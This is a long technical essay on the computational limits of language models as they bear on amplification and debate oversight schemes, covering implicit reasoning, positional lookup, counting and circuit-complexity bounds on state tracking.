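Training can move a language model's written reasoning into a single pass for some tasks. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trained GPT-2 Small to write out its working for multiplication, then removed the working a few tokens at a time. Afterwards, the model multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, whereas training directly on the answers gave 0%. For eleven-digit numbers, it still needed to write out some of the working. On school mathematics problems, the larger Mistral 7B reached 51% with this method and 68% when it wrote out its reasoning.

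The result depends heavily on the task. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the answers it gave after reasoning, without the reasoning. On school mathematics, the model scored about 92%, compared with 94% when it wrote out its reasoning. On graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors, its score fell from 92% to 12%.

One variant trained directly on pairs of questions and solutions, as amplification does. It correctly colored 88.7% of graphs like those in training, which needed three or four colors, but only 11.4% of graphs that needed six. A designer who tested X only on questions like those in training would have missed this failure.

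Kalwar and colleagues also had the model absorb only part of the reasoning and write the rest. When it absorbed 30% to 70%, it scored 4 to 5 points higher on graph coloring than when it wrote its full reasoning, and it used fewer tokens. An amplification scheme could likewise let X write some intermediate steps if its training examples include them.

### Counting steps without finding them

In permutation powering, k is the number of steps to take, not the position of a step to find. Every step applies the same σ, so the second half of the computation uses the same rule as the first. A transcript with a different event at each step needs another kind of subquestion. For example, one person starts in room 4 in the series of eight room swaps. H can ask where that person is after event 4, and the answer is room 1. H must then ask where someone who is in room 1 after event 4 will be after event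 8, and the answer is room 3. The second subquestion has to specify the interval from event 5 to event 8, and X has to find those events in the context.

Neither task tests this. The context was an unordered set of facts, and the network had no position encoding for them. X could tell the first symbol of a fact from the second, but not the sixth fact from the seventh. It looked up facts by content, matching x to find σ(x) and a variable's name to find its definition. Order didn't matter in the assignments task because the program never reassigned a variable. With room swaps, by contrast, changing the order can change the result. A designer could label each swap with its event number so that X could find it by matching, but X would still have to combine the swaps in the right order.

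The experiments also avoided errors in reading the context. When H asked for σ(x) or the definition of a variable, a program returned the correct answer. In a real scheme, a model or a person would have to find that fact in a document and might pick the wrong line.

All the test questions stayed within the range of sizes and values of k used in training, so the results do not show whether X could have computed σ^100. Further training could extend this range, because σ^100(x) is σ^50(σ^50(x)) and H needs only answers that X already gives, but X's fixed number of layers would eventually limit it.

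A related method extends the range without a decomposer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. It then repeatedly had the model solve problems one digit longer and trained it on its own answers. The model reached almost perfect accuracy at 100 digits. On multiplication and mazes, mistakes in the model's answers built up and training failed until the answers were filtered by length and by majority vote. Amplification has a similar weakness, since X's training answers also come partly from X.

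### Later experiments with people and language models

Christiano and colleagues left open whether people can break down real questions, which have no simple halving rule. The research organization Ought (2020) tested part of this by having people judge an argument one step at a time. Judges who saw no breakdown of the argument did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With the breakdown, judges could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

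*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied a form of iterated amplification to whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, and GPT-3 summarized them, then summarized the summaries until one was left. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, so human judgment replaced the hard-coded rule for combining answers, though the splitting remained fixed.

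The tree of summaries let GPT-3 summarize books with hundreds of thousands of words, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Training on only the first group of passages and their joint summary worked about as well as training on the full tree. This shows that decomposition can let a model handle tasks much longer than those it was trained on, if the tree is still used after training. The summaries were still much worse than human ones on average, partly because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

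The program gave GPT-3 each passage, so the model never had to find, say, the fortieth one itself. But it lacked some of the state, because its input held only the passage and whatever earlier summaries fit. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The input did not make this clear, and the model summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book directly. That would have required a much longer context window and saved little computation, because summarizing the individual passages took most of it. The final step of amplification, in which X gives the whole answer alone, therefore remained untested on this task.

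*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exact lookups with a language model reading real papers. A developer wrote the decomposition, inspected the failures and refined the steps that had caused them. To identify the placebo in a clinical trial, for example, the model first searched for the relevant section, which was again lookup by content, and then answered from it. Accuracy on this task rose from 25% to 65%, and on questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%. The developers knew the correct answers while making these improvements, whereas an overseer usually would not.

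In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the model also wrote the subquestions itself. It answered each in a separate context and combined the results. A subquestion could refer to the answer to another one, and the model filled in that answer once it was available, which is a recorded lookup in a short list. Average accuracy on four sets of questions was 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary written reasoning. But the final answer depended more on the stated steps, changing more often when the researchers inserted mistakes into them. That is useful for oversight, but training X to answer alone would remove the steps.

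Learning to split questions also seems to be the easier half of amplification for language models. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models to imitate a large model's decompositions and, separately, its solutions. The ability to decompose problems transferred well to new tasks and datasets, but the ability to solve them was harder to transfer and generalized poorly. This supports Christiano and colleagues' expectation that H′ can learn easily, but suggests that X may have more trouble because it has to learn the solutions.

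Recent recursive agents keep the tree and avoid this difficulty. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to split tasks, solve the parts and score the results, with copies of the model handling the subtasks. It cites earlier work in which training on shallow trees carried over to deeper ones. The training relies on checking whether the whole task succeeded, whereas amplification is meant for tasks where no such check exists.

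## Looking up a recorded step by its number

In the amplification experiments, a program fetched each fact by name, so X never had to find one by its place in a sequence. A debater with a complete transcript must find entries by their position. When a bisection debate reaches event 6, the debater needs the sixth entry. Under the full-transcript protocol, a debater who finds a mistake must give the number of the entry that contains it.

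Theorists study the simplest form of this lookup as the index task. The input is a row of bits followed by a number k, and the correct output is the k-th bit. The answer is already recorded in the input, but because the bits have no labels, a model can find it only by its position.

### One attention layer is enough in principle

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, construct a transformer that solves the index task with a single attention layer. Its position encoding supplies the numbers j and j² for the token at position j. The last token holds k, and the layer gives every position a score:

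score(j) = 4γkj − 2γj²

Here γ is a positive constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. To see where the score peaks, it helps to rewrite it:

score(j) = 2γk² − 2γ(j − k)²

The first term is the same for every position. The second is zero at j = k and negative everywhere else, so position k has the highest score. Its neighbours score 2γ less, and positions two places away score 8γ less.

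Suppose the input is the eight states from the room-swap table, each a single token, without event numbers, and the question is which state comes sixth. With k = 6 and γ = 1, the score is 24j − 2j².

| Entry j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 22 | 40 | 54 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
| Share of the weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 10.6% | 78.7% | 10.6% | 0.03% |

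This is accurate enough for bits, because the weighted sum is at least 0.78 if the sixth bit is 1 and at most 0.22 if it is 0. Entries that hold a whole state need a more precise lookup, and setting γ = 3 raises entry 6's share of the weight to 99.5%. A longer list hardly changes these shares, because distant entries get almost no weight.

The scores grow with the length of the list. The peak is 2γk², so with γ = 1 it is 72 for the sixth entry and 2,000,000 for the thousandth, while the lead over the neighbours is 2 in both cases. For the thousandth entry, the layer has to distinguish 2,000,000 from 1,999,998, a difference of one part in a million. A larger γ does not help, because it multiplies the scores and the lead by the same factor.

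Dooley and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, but real models round. Many run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024, this format can represent only multiples of 4. If k is 17, the scores of entries 16, 17 and 18 should be 576, 578 and 576, but all three round to 576, so the layer cannot distinguish the entries. A 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits has the same problem at entry 4,097.

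*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) gives a construction whose scores do not grow with k. It places entry j on a circle at an angle of j radians, and the entry's score is a constant times cos(k − j), which is highest at j = k. Precision is still a problem, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Entry 50 therefore scores 99.98% as high as entry 6 when k = 6. To give entry 6 a lead of 2 over entry 50, the constant has to be about 13,000.

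Both difficulties come from representing a position by one or two quantities that vary smoothly. If the encoding instead held the position's binary digits, the score could be the number of matching digits. The right entry would then score at least one point higher than any other, and no score would exceed 10 for a thousand entries. This is close to lookup by content, which would also be possible if the transcript included step numbers.

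Unlike the construction, a language model must also convert k from a token such as "6" into whatever form its positions take, and it must count entries rather than tokens.

### When the number comes after the transcript

The one-layer solution works because attention can still reach every earlier token when the question arrives. Some other architectures give up this access to save computation. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba do the same with a simpler update rule. Masked linear attention replaces the softmax with a formula that reduces all earlier tokens to running sums.

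Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that small models of these three kinds, with any constant number of layers, cannot solve the index task when the index comes last. "Small" means the number of parameters grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, the number of bits.

The proof considers the moment when the index arrives, when the model has already read the bits and retains only the summary. For each of the 2ⁿ possible rows of bits, the summary must produce the right answer to all n possible questions. The VC dimension of a calculation is the largest number of questions it can answer in every possible combination as its parameters vary. The summary serves as the parameters here, so the VC dimension must be at least n. But for a calculation with t operations and p parameters, the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to t²p², so it can't reach n if t and p are too small. The argument holds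 even for numbers of unlimited precision.

If the index comes first, the recurrent network has the advantage because it needs only one layer, while small softmax transformers, state-space models and linear-attention models all need two. The recurrent network stores the index and then keeps the bit at that position. In the transformer, the first layer passes the index to every position, each position checks whether its own number matches, and the second layer attends to the one that does. A single layer fails because the token that gives the answer does not yet have the index when it attends to the bits. In a chat, the answer also usually begins a few tokens after the step number, so a language model needs an extra layer too, but language models have plenty of layers.

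This is a reason for a designer using a recurrent or state-space model to put the step number before the transcript. That is awkward in a bisection debate, because B's choices determine the step numbers during the debate. The designer would have to supply the transcript again after each choice, or use a model with at least some softmax attention.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained small models with one to four layers from scratch on rows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, with five runs for each configuration. A run counted as a success only if it reached perfect accuracy on 2,000 test examples. The table separates configurations for which the theory provides a small solution from those for which it rules one out as n grows.

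| Number of bits | Successful runs where a small solution exists | Successful runs where none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 of 40 | 70 of 75 |
| 16 | 40 of 40 | 51 of 75 |
| 32 | 40 of 40 | 13 of 75 |
| 64 | 38 of 40 | 0 of 75 |

With 64 bits and the index last, the one-layer softmax transformer reached 100% accuracy in every run. The other architectures did best with four layers, averaging 85% for masked linear attention, 80% for Mamba and 74% for a recurrent network. Guessing gives 50%. This pattern closely matches the theory, although the theorem describes what happens as n grows and does not predict failure at exactly 64, and a failed training run does not prove that a solution is impossible.

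Success also depended on the position encoding. In preliminary runs with 64 bits, an encoding built from the position and its square, which Dooley and colleagues also use, succeeded in 26 of 27 runs. Encodings that the model learned succeeded in 8 of 27. Rotary encoding, which many language models use, rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on the position. It succeeded in all 12 runs with 32 bits but in 6 of 12 with 64 bits.

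Even the successful models did not learn to index at every length. After training on 64 bits, they scored about 51% on 32 bits and 50% on 128. Kozachinskiy and colleagues had not expected much transfer, since each model was trained on only one length and its encoding represented positions as fractions of that length. A lookup by position that works at one length may fail at another, which is one likely reason models struggle with longer transcripts.

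### What trained language models do

In their position-curse experiments, Zhang and colleagues used lists of 5, 10 or 20 items, either single letters or words. Each question gave a distance from the start of the list, from its end, or from another item. In the examples below, the list is K, T, B, R, M.

| Starting point | Formula | Question for an item | Question for a position |
|---|---|---|---|
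| Start of the list | S[n] | Which item is 2nd from the start? T | What is T's position from the start? 2 |
| End of the list | S[−n] | Which item is 2nd from the end? R | What is R's position from the end? 2 |
| Forward from an item | S[r + n] | Which item is two places after T? R | How many places after T is R? 2 |
| Backward from an item | S[r − n] | Which item is one place before B? T | How many places before B is T? 1 |

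In the formulas, S is the list, r is the position where the count starts, and n is the distance. Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same kind, so that a model would not fail merely because it misunderstood the question or counted from zero.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues asked how many items the list contained. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always answered correctly, and the versions with 4 and 2 billion parameters did so 96% and 78% of the time. Yet the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy at fetching items from a 20-item list fell from 83.9% when counting from the start to 16.1% when counting from the end. It gave the correct distance between two items 15.2% of the time. The smallest version was right on 22.9% of lookups from the start and 5.8% from the end, compared with 5% for guessing.

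The mistakes also differed. With 10 letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to forward questions tended to be close to the right position. On backward questions, it kept returning the same few positions, whichever one the question specified. In a debate, the first kind of error would bring up a step near the right one, while the second could bring up almost any step.

Larger Gemma and GPT models did better and came close to perfect accuracy when counting from the start, but they were still less accurate when counting from the end. Zhang and colleagues tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on lists of 20 letters and report that they too were much less accurate when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last letter of the four-letter list X, V, Z, Y wrong 27% of the time. When given code with only two branches, it usually failed to return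 the second-to-last branch, which is the first.

All of these results come from models with reasoning turned off. Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning only on Qwen models, which could write up to 256 tokens before answering. Reasoning made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy for the versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy across forward and backward questions rose from 63% to 94%. Nearly all of the gain came on backward questions, where the model still made frequent errors. 256 tokens are enough to number 20 letters but leave little room for checking, so the test may understate what reasoning can do.

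Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a retest on them. These figures are therefore a reason for a designer to test a current model before using it, with the same reasoning setting it will have in the debate.

### Training on position questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness. They generated about 70,000 training examples from artificial lists, lines of code, and lists and tables in existing datasets, with most questions running backward or starting from another item. They then trained the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy improved in all four model families they tested. Training all the parameters did not consistently improve accuracy, but it used only a fifth of the data, so the comparison does not establish that LoRA is better.

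To see whether the skill carried over, they asked the models to evaluate short Python expressions, which were not in the training data. In Python, X[i] is the item at position i in list X, counting from zero, and X[−i] is the i-th item from the end. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 were as follows.

| Type of expression | Example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
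| Forward | X[i] | 93% | 99% |
| Backward | X[−i] | 17% | 71% |
| Calculated position | X[a + b] | 22% | 68% |
| Lookup after another operation | sorted(X)[i] | 23% | 72% |
| Nested | X[X[i]] | 6% | 44% |

Such large gains from fairly light training suggest that the untrained model had the layers it needed but had not learned to use them for this purpose. The benefit varied between models, however, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved only from 43.8% to 52.6% on average.

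The nested expressions matter most for the full-transcript protocol. In X[X[i]], the model looks up an entry, finds a number there and uses it as the position of a second entry. A debater does the same when it reads that one step relies on the result of step 4 and then goes to step 4. Even after training, the model got more than half of the nested expressions wrong.

### Finding the i-th request in a long conversation

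Most tests of long inputs require a model to find a fact by its content, but multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) also requires it to use order. In OpenAI's version, a long artificial conversation contains 2, 4 or 8 identical user requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one, such as the third. Matching the wording of the request narrows the search to a few places, and the model must then choose among them by their order.

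Scores on the version with eight requests have risen quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks*, an article from March 2026, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million tokens. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million.

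These scores show that a model can now choose the i-th of a few matching passages even in a long input. They are weaker evidence about lookup in a long transcript, because i never exceeds 8 and the requests have identical wording, which makes them easy to pick out. A model that reasons first can list the eight matches and count along the list, but finding the 400th of 1,000 differently worded steps would require a much longer count. Opus 4.6 also did well on MRCR for its time, but it failed on the list of four letters.

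### How a transformer keeps count

Attention is poorly suited to counting the entries of an unnumbered transcript because its weights always add up to 1. If a layer spreads its weight evenly over all earlier tokens, and the value is 1 for each token that ends an entry and 0 for the rest, the layer outputs the proportion of tokens that end an entry. This is 0.3 both for 3 entries in 10 tokens and for 30 entries in 100. Dooley and colleagues use the same kind of layer to compare the proportion of 1s in a row of bits with a fixed number, a task that requires only the proportion.

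A special token at the beginning provides a way around this. If a layer spreads its weight evenly over that token and the c entry endings so far, the first token's share is 1/(c + 1), which determines c. But the share shrinks by less with each entry. It falls from 1/10 to 1/11 at the tenth entry and from 1/1,000 to 1/1,001 at the thousandth, a change of about one millionth, so large counts again require high precision. *Counting in Small Transformers*, a study of how simple models count the items in a sequence, found that softmax and a starting token made counting more robust when each token's list of numbers was short.

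*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, keeps a count when it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word still fits.

The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions. If the model used a straight line for counts up to 150, either the numbers for large counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Winding the curve through more dimensions keeps the counts separate without making the numbers large. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of one count with that of another, its prediction of a line break changed accordingly, so the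 model uses this representation.

The count is approximate. Several attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each compute their own set of weights, together estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average length of about four characters, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the count from an early layer, and it was typically off by about 5 characters. Large counts are less precise because the internal features that respond to particular counts cover wider ranges as the count grows.

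An estimate like this would be of little use for naming a step, because an error of one gives the wrong answer. A model may count list items more exactly than characters, since the end of each item is visible to it. But steps vary in length, as words do, so the number of tokens is only a rough guide to the number of steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also disturbed the count deliberately. Some of the heads that look back to the last line break also respond to a pair of at signs (@@), which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting this pair into ordinary prose drew some of these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code. Transcripts of programming work are full of such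 symbols, but nobody has shown that they disturb the counting of steps in the same way.

The mechanism may work better in some models than in others. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking test on open models and found that size alone did not determine how well they performed.

### How far models can count

Zhang and colleagues observed near-perfect counting on lists of up to 20 items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested how long a list can get before models stop counting reliably. They gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and increased the length one item at a time. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

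The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 92, GPT-5.4 reached 208, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to the limit and then collapsed within a narrow range. A successful test on 50 steps is therefore little evidence that a model can handle 500.

The form of the items also affected counting. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did. Tokenization is one possible reason. A letter and its separator may form one token or several, so the number of tokens may not match the number of items. Earlier studies traced mistakes in counting letters and words to tokenization, but Dai and Fan did not isolate the cause.

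Dai and Fan also looked inside six open models and found that a simple linear formula could often recover the exact count from the early layers, but less often from the last layer. Past a model's limit, the early layers still held a rough signal that grew with the true count, while the signal in the last layer fell as the true count grew. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar split. As Dai and Fan summarize it, a later layer overwrites a nearly exact count. Reading the count from a model's internals would not fully solve the problem, however, because no layer in Dai and Fan's models held the exact count past the limit.

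In the 77 models that Dai and Fan ran with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when reasoning. They attribute this to the items being identical. If a model notes that it has counted 40 items, nothing in the input shows which item was the fortieth. The lines of a transcript usually differ, so a model can copy each line and write a number next to it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how written reasoning improves counting in long inputs. Dai and Fan's limits are therefore probably too low for a model that can number distinct steps as it reasons.

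They may be too optimistic for a model that has to answer at once and count only certain lines, as in "which was the third event to change room 3?" When Dai and Fan mixed in items that the models had to ignore, accuracy without reasoning fell to between 10% and 48%, even at counts well within each model's limit.

### Why counting back from the end is harder

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model internally numbers the items in a list as it reads them. It could then report the list's length by reading the number attached to the last item, and find the sixth item by looking for the one numbered 6, without doing arithmetic on positions.

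Counting from the end of a list takes only a few dependent operations, so depth is not the obstacle. In a list of L items, the n-th from the end is item L + 1 − n from the start. To find the second-to-last of eight states, a model has to establish that L is 8, calculate 8 + 1 − 2 = 7, and look up item 7. To find a known item's position from the end, the model has to find both that item's number and the last item's number before it can subtract.

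Zhang and colleagues speculate that models still fail because, with rotary encoding, position affects only how strongly one token attends to another. The information that attention passes on does not include position, so later layers do not automatically receive two positions to subtract. This explanation is somewhat at odds with their idea that models number the items internally, since a model that does so has the positions in a usable form.

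The line-breaking study shows that a transformer can learn to compare two counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the current character count with the line width to work out how many characters are left. An attention head rotates one of the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head responds strongly when the difference falls in a certain range. One head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could together. The study covered differences of less than 40 characters, in a task that is common in training data.

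Models have probably had much less practice at finding the seventh item from the end of a list, which would explain why moderate training helped as much as it did. A designer who knows the transcript's length can also avoid the problem by having a program do the subtraction and asking for the seventh entry rather than the second from the end.

### From a wrong entry to its number

Zhang and colleagues asked models for the position of a given item. This tests only the last part of an error-location query, in which the model reports the number of an entry it has already recognized as wrong. If the model numbers the entries internally, this part should be fairly easy when counting from the start, because the model can find the entry by its content and read off its number. Models are usually told to report the first wrong step by its position from the start, which at least avoids the direction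 in which they are weakest.

Steps are harder to look up in a transcript than in a list of different letters because the same state can occur twice. If a ninth event swapped rooms 2 and 5 again, the state would return to EBDAC, which is also entry 7. Suppose A mistakenly wrote ECDAB for entry 9, repeating the correct entry 8. A model that searches for the text of the wrong entry finds both places and may report 8. To tell them apart, it would also have to match the events on either side.

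Checking an entry for mistakes also requires finding items by position. To check entry 6, a model must find event 6 and the previous entry, entry 5. In a table with one event and one state per line, most of this information is close together. If the events and states are in separate lists, the model has to match the sixth item of one with the sixth item of the other, and an off-by-one error makes correct entries look wrong.

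Even a small counting error directs the judge to the wrong step. Most of the small errors that Dai and Fan recorded were off by one to five items. In longer rows, some models were off by round numbers. In one set of tests, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its limit were exactly 100 too low, even though the model reasons before it answers. A debater that made the same error in a transcript would correctly recognize a mistake in entry 250 but report it as entry 150.

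## Computing a state that was never written down

If nobody has recorded the state at a step, a model has to derive it from the events. Complexity theorists have studied how much of this a transformer can do in a single forward pass, and their standard hard case is equivalent to tracking swaps among five rooms.

### The word problem for five items

There are 120 ways to rearrange five people among five rooms, one to a room, counting the one that leaves everybody in place. This set of rearrangements is called S₅. The word problem for S₅ is to take a series of rearrangements (a "word" in algebra), of any length, and find the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Swapping two people is one kind of rearrangement, and a series of swaps can produce any other.

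Asking about only one person does not make the problem easier in general. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a document that lists swaps of numbered balls. Answering "where does ball 5 end up?" for every possible list already requires solving the word problem.

The record's notation affects how hard the state is to track. Merrill and colleagues prove that chess positions are as hard to track as S₅ when the record gives each move only as a starting square and a target square. Twelve such moves can swap two pieces without naming either. Standard chess notation, which names the moving piece, may make tracking easier.

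### Two classes of circuits

The theory compares a transformer with a circuit like those used to analyze debate, except that a gate may have more than two inputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the time it needs if its gates work in parallel. Because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, theorists consider a family with one circuit for each length n. They ask how the depth grows with n while the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

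TC⁰ is the class of problems that such families can solve at constant depth using threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A threshold gate can have any number of inputs, so a single gate can determine whether most of a million bits are 1.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed amount of depth.

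Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains more problems (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but this is a conjecture. Merrill and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, and Lee still treated the inequality as a conjecture on November 18, 2026.

In 1986, David Barrington proved that the S₅ word problem is complete for NC¹, meaning that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into a series of rearrangements of five items. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the word problem, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

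Five is the smallest number of items for which this holds. With three items, a circuit can get the answer by counting, because it only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and count rotations modulo 3. Rearrangements of four items also break down into counters of this kind. Mathematicians call such groups solvable, and S₅ is not solvable.

### What the limit implies for a transformer

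Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ contains every problem that a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can solve in one pass. "Log-precision" means that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. This is enough to store a position in the input, but not the whole input. Each layer works in parallel, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can reproduce it, and a fixed number of these circuits stacked together still has constant depth.

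Together with Barrington's theorem, this implies that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed transformer can give the correct state in one pass for every series of swaps of every length.

The theorem implies that each transformer gets at least one series wrong at some lengths, but it does not give those lengths or the share of series the model gets wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. A designer therefore cannot use the theorem to show that a model will fail on 50 events, or even on 5,000. The theorem also does not apply to a model that reads back its own output, so written reasoning can overcome the limit.

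A debate may concern a program with far more states than five rooms allow. Some problems such programs can solve, such as systems of linear equations, are as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. To establish the limit for these problems, Merrill and Sabharwal need only the safer assumption that TC⁰ does not contain every polynomial-time problem.

### State-space models have the same limit

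State-space models seem better suited to the task, because they update a stored state after every token. At step i, a layer computes

h(i) = A(i) · h(i − 1) + B(i) · x(i)

where x(i) is the input, h(i) is the stored state, and A(i) and B(i) are matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove that the best-known models of this kind are nevertheless limited to TC⁰. In the S4 model, A is the same at every step, so many steps amount to a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A(i) is diagonal, which means that it only rescales each stored number separately. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the order of room swaps matters. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute both kinds of product.

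Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, extended this limit to numbers whose length grows as a power of n. So replacing a transformer with Mamba does not remove the theoretical obstacle. A classical recurrent network avoids this obstacle because it applies a nonlinear function at every step and can follow the swaps one at a time with a single layer.

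Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on three groups with 60 elements each. The first, A₅, consists of the rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, and its word problem is as hard as that of S₅. The second is addition modulo 60, where order is irrelevant. The third, A₄ × Z₅, is a solvable group in which order matters. For each input length, they looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. On A₅, the transformer, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the input grew, while a recurrent network needed only one.

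The three architectures also needed more and more layers on A₄ × Z₅, even though its word problem is in TC⁰. Either these models cannot express all of TC⁰, or training does not find the constant-depth solution. Either way, real models reach their limits on problems that the theorem does not rule out.

### Merging eight swaps in three levels

Within this limit, a transformer can follow more events than it has layers by merging neighbouring swaps. To work this out for all eight room swaps, we can write each rearrangement as five digits, one for each room, giving the room that its new occupant came from. Event 1, which swaps rooms 1 and 2, is 21345.

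| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Single events | 21345, 13245, 42315, 12543, 14325, 32145, 12354, 15342 |
| 1: pairs | Events 1–2: 23145; events 3–4: 42513; events 5–6: 34125; events 7–8: 14352 |
| 2: pairs of pairs | Events 1–4: 43521; events 5–8: 32154 |
| 3: all events | Events 1–8: 53412 |

Merging two codes replaces each digit of the later code with the digit at that position in the earlier one. For example, when events 1–2 (23145) merge with events 3–4 (42513), the fourth digit of the later code, for room 4, is 1. The first digit of the earlier code is 2, so the fourth digit of the result is 2. Applying the last code, 53412, to the starting order ABCDE gives ECDAB, the correct final state.

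The code for events 5 to 8, 32154, does not depend on the state after event 4. Each level doubles the number of events covered, so 10 levels are enough for 1,000 events and 20 for a million.

A transformer can carry out overlapping merges ending at each event, not just the eighth. At event 6, the first level covers events 5 and 6, the second covers events 3 to 6, and the third adds events 1 and 2. The result is 52431, so the state after event 6 is EBDCA. The same three levels are therefore enough to answer any query about these eight events.

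*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that needs far fewer layers than steps. It proves that every process with finitely many states has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Solvable processes also have a constant-depth shortcut, built from counters and from memory cells that later events can overwrite. In the simplest case, a light switch, one layer can count the flips and check whether the count is odd. For processes that contain S₅, a constant-depth shortcut would imply TC⁰ = NC¹.

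In the general construction of a shortcut, the network's width grows with the number of possible states, because a merged block has to specify where each state leads. A person can be in only five rooms, so five digits are enough. A program with 30 bits of memory has about a billion states, and a table with an entry for each would be far too large. Unless the program's updates have a compact form, as swaps do, merging blocks doesn't help with the large states that many debates would involve.

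### What training produces

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, using random sequences of 100 events and providing the correct state after every event. With enough layers, accuracy was above 99% for all 19, including S₅. These figures come from the best of 20 training runs, and training was highly unstable. Accuracy on S₅ was still 99.6% when the labels gave the position of only one item.

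The learned solutions depended heavily on what the training data covered. On the light-switch problem, accuracy fell when the share of flips differed from training, probably because the networks had rarely or never seen the resulting counts. It also fell on longer sequences. When labels for S₅ were sparse, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network still learned one.

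In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to follow rearrangements of three and five items so they could find out which method networks use. They generated a million sequences of 100 events. They tested whether a simple classifier could read the current state from each layer. They also ran a model on a sequence with a changed first event, then restored the original internal values for the beginning of the sequence at one layer to see whether the original answer came back.

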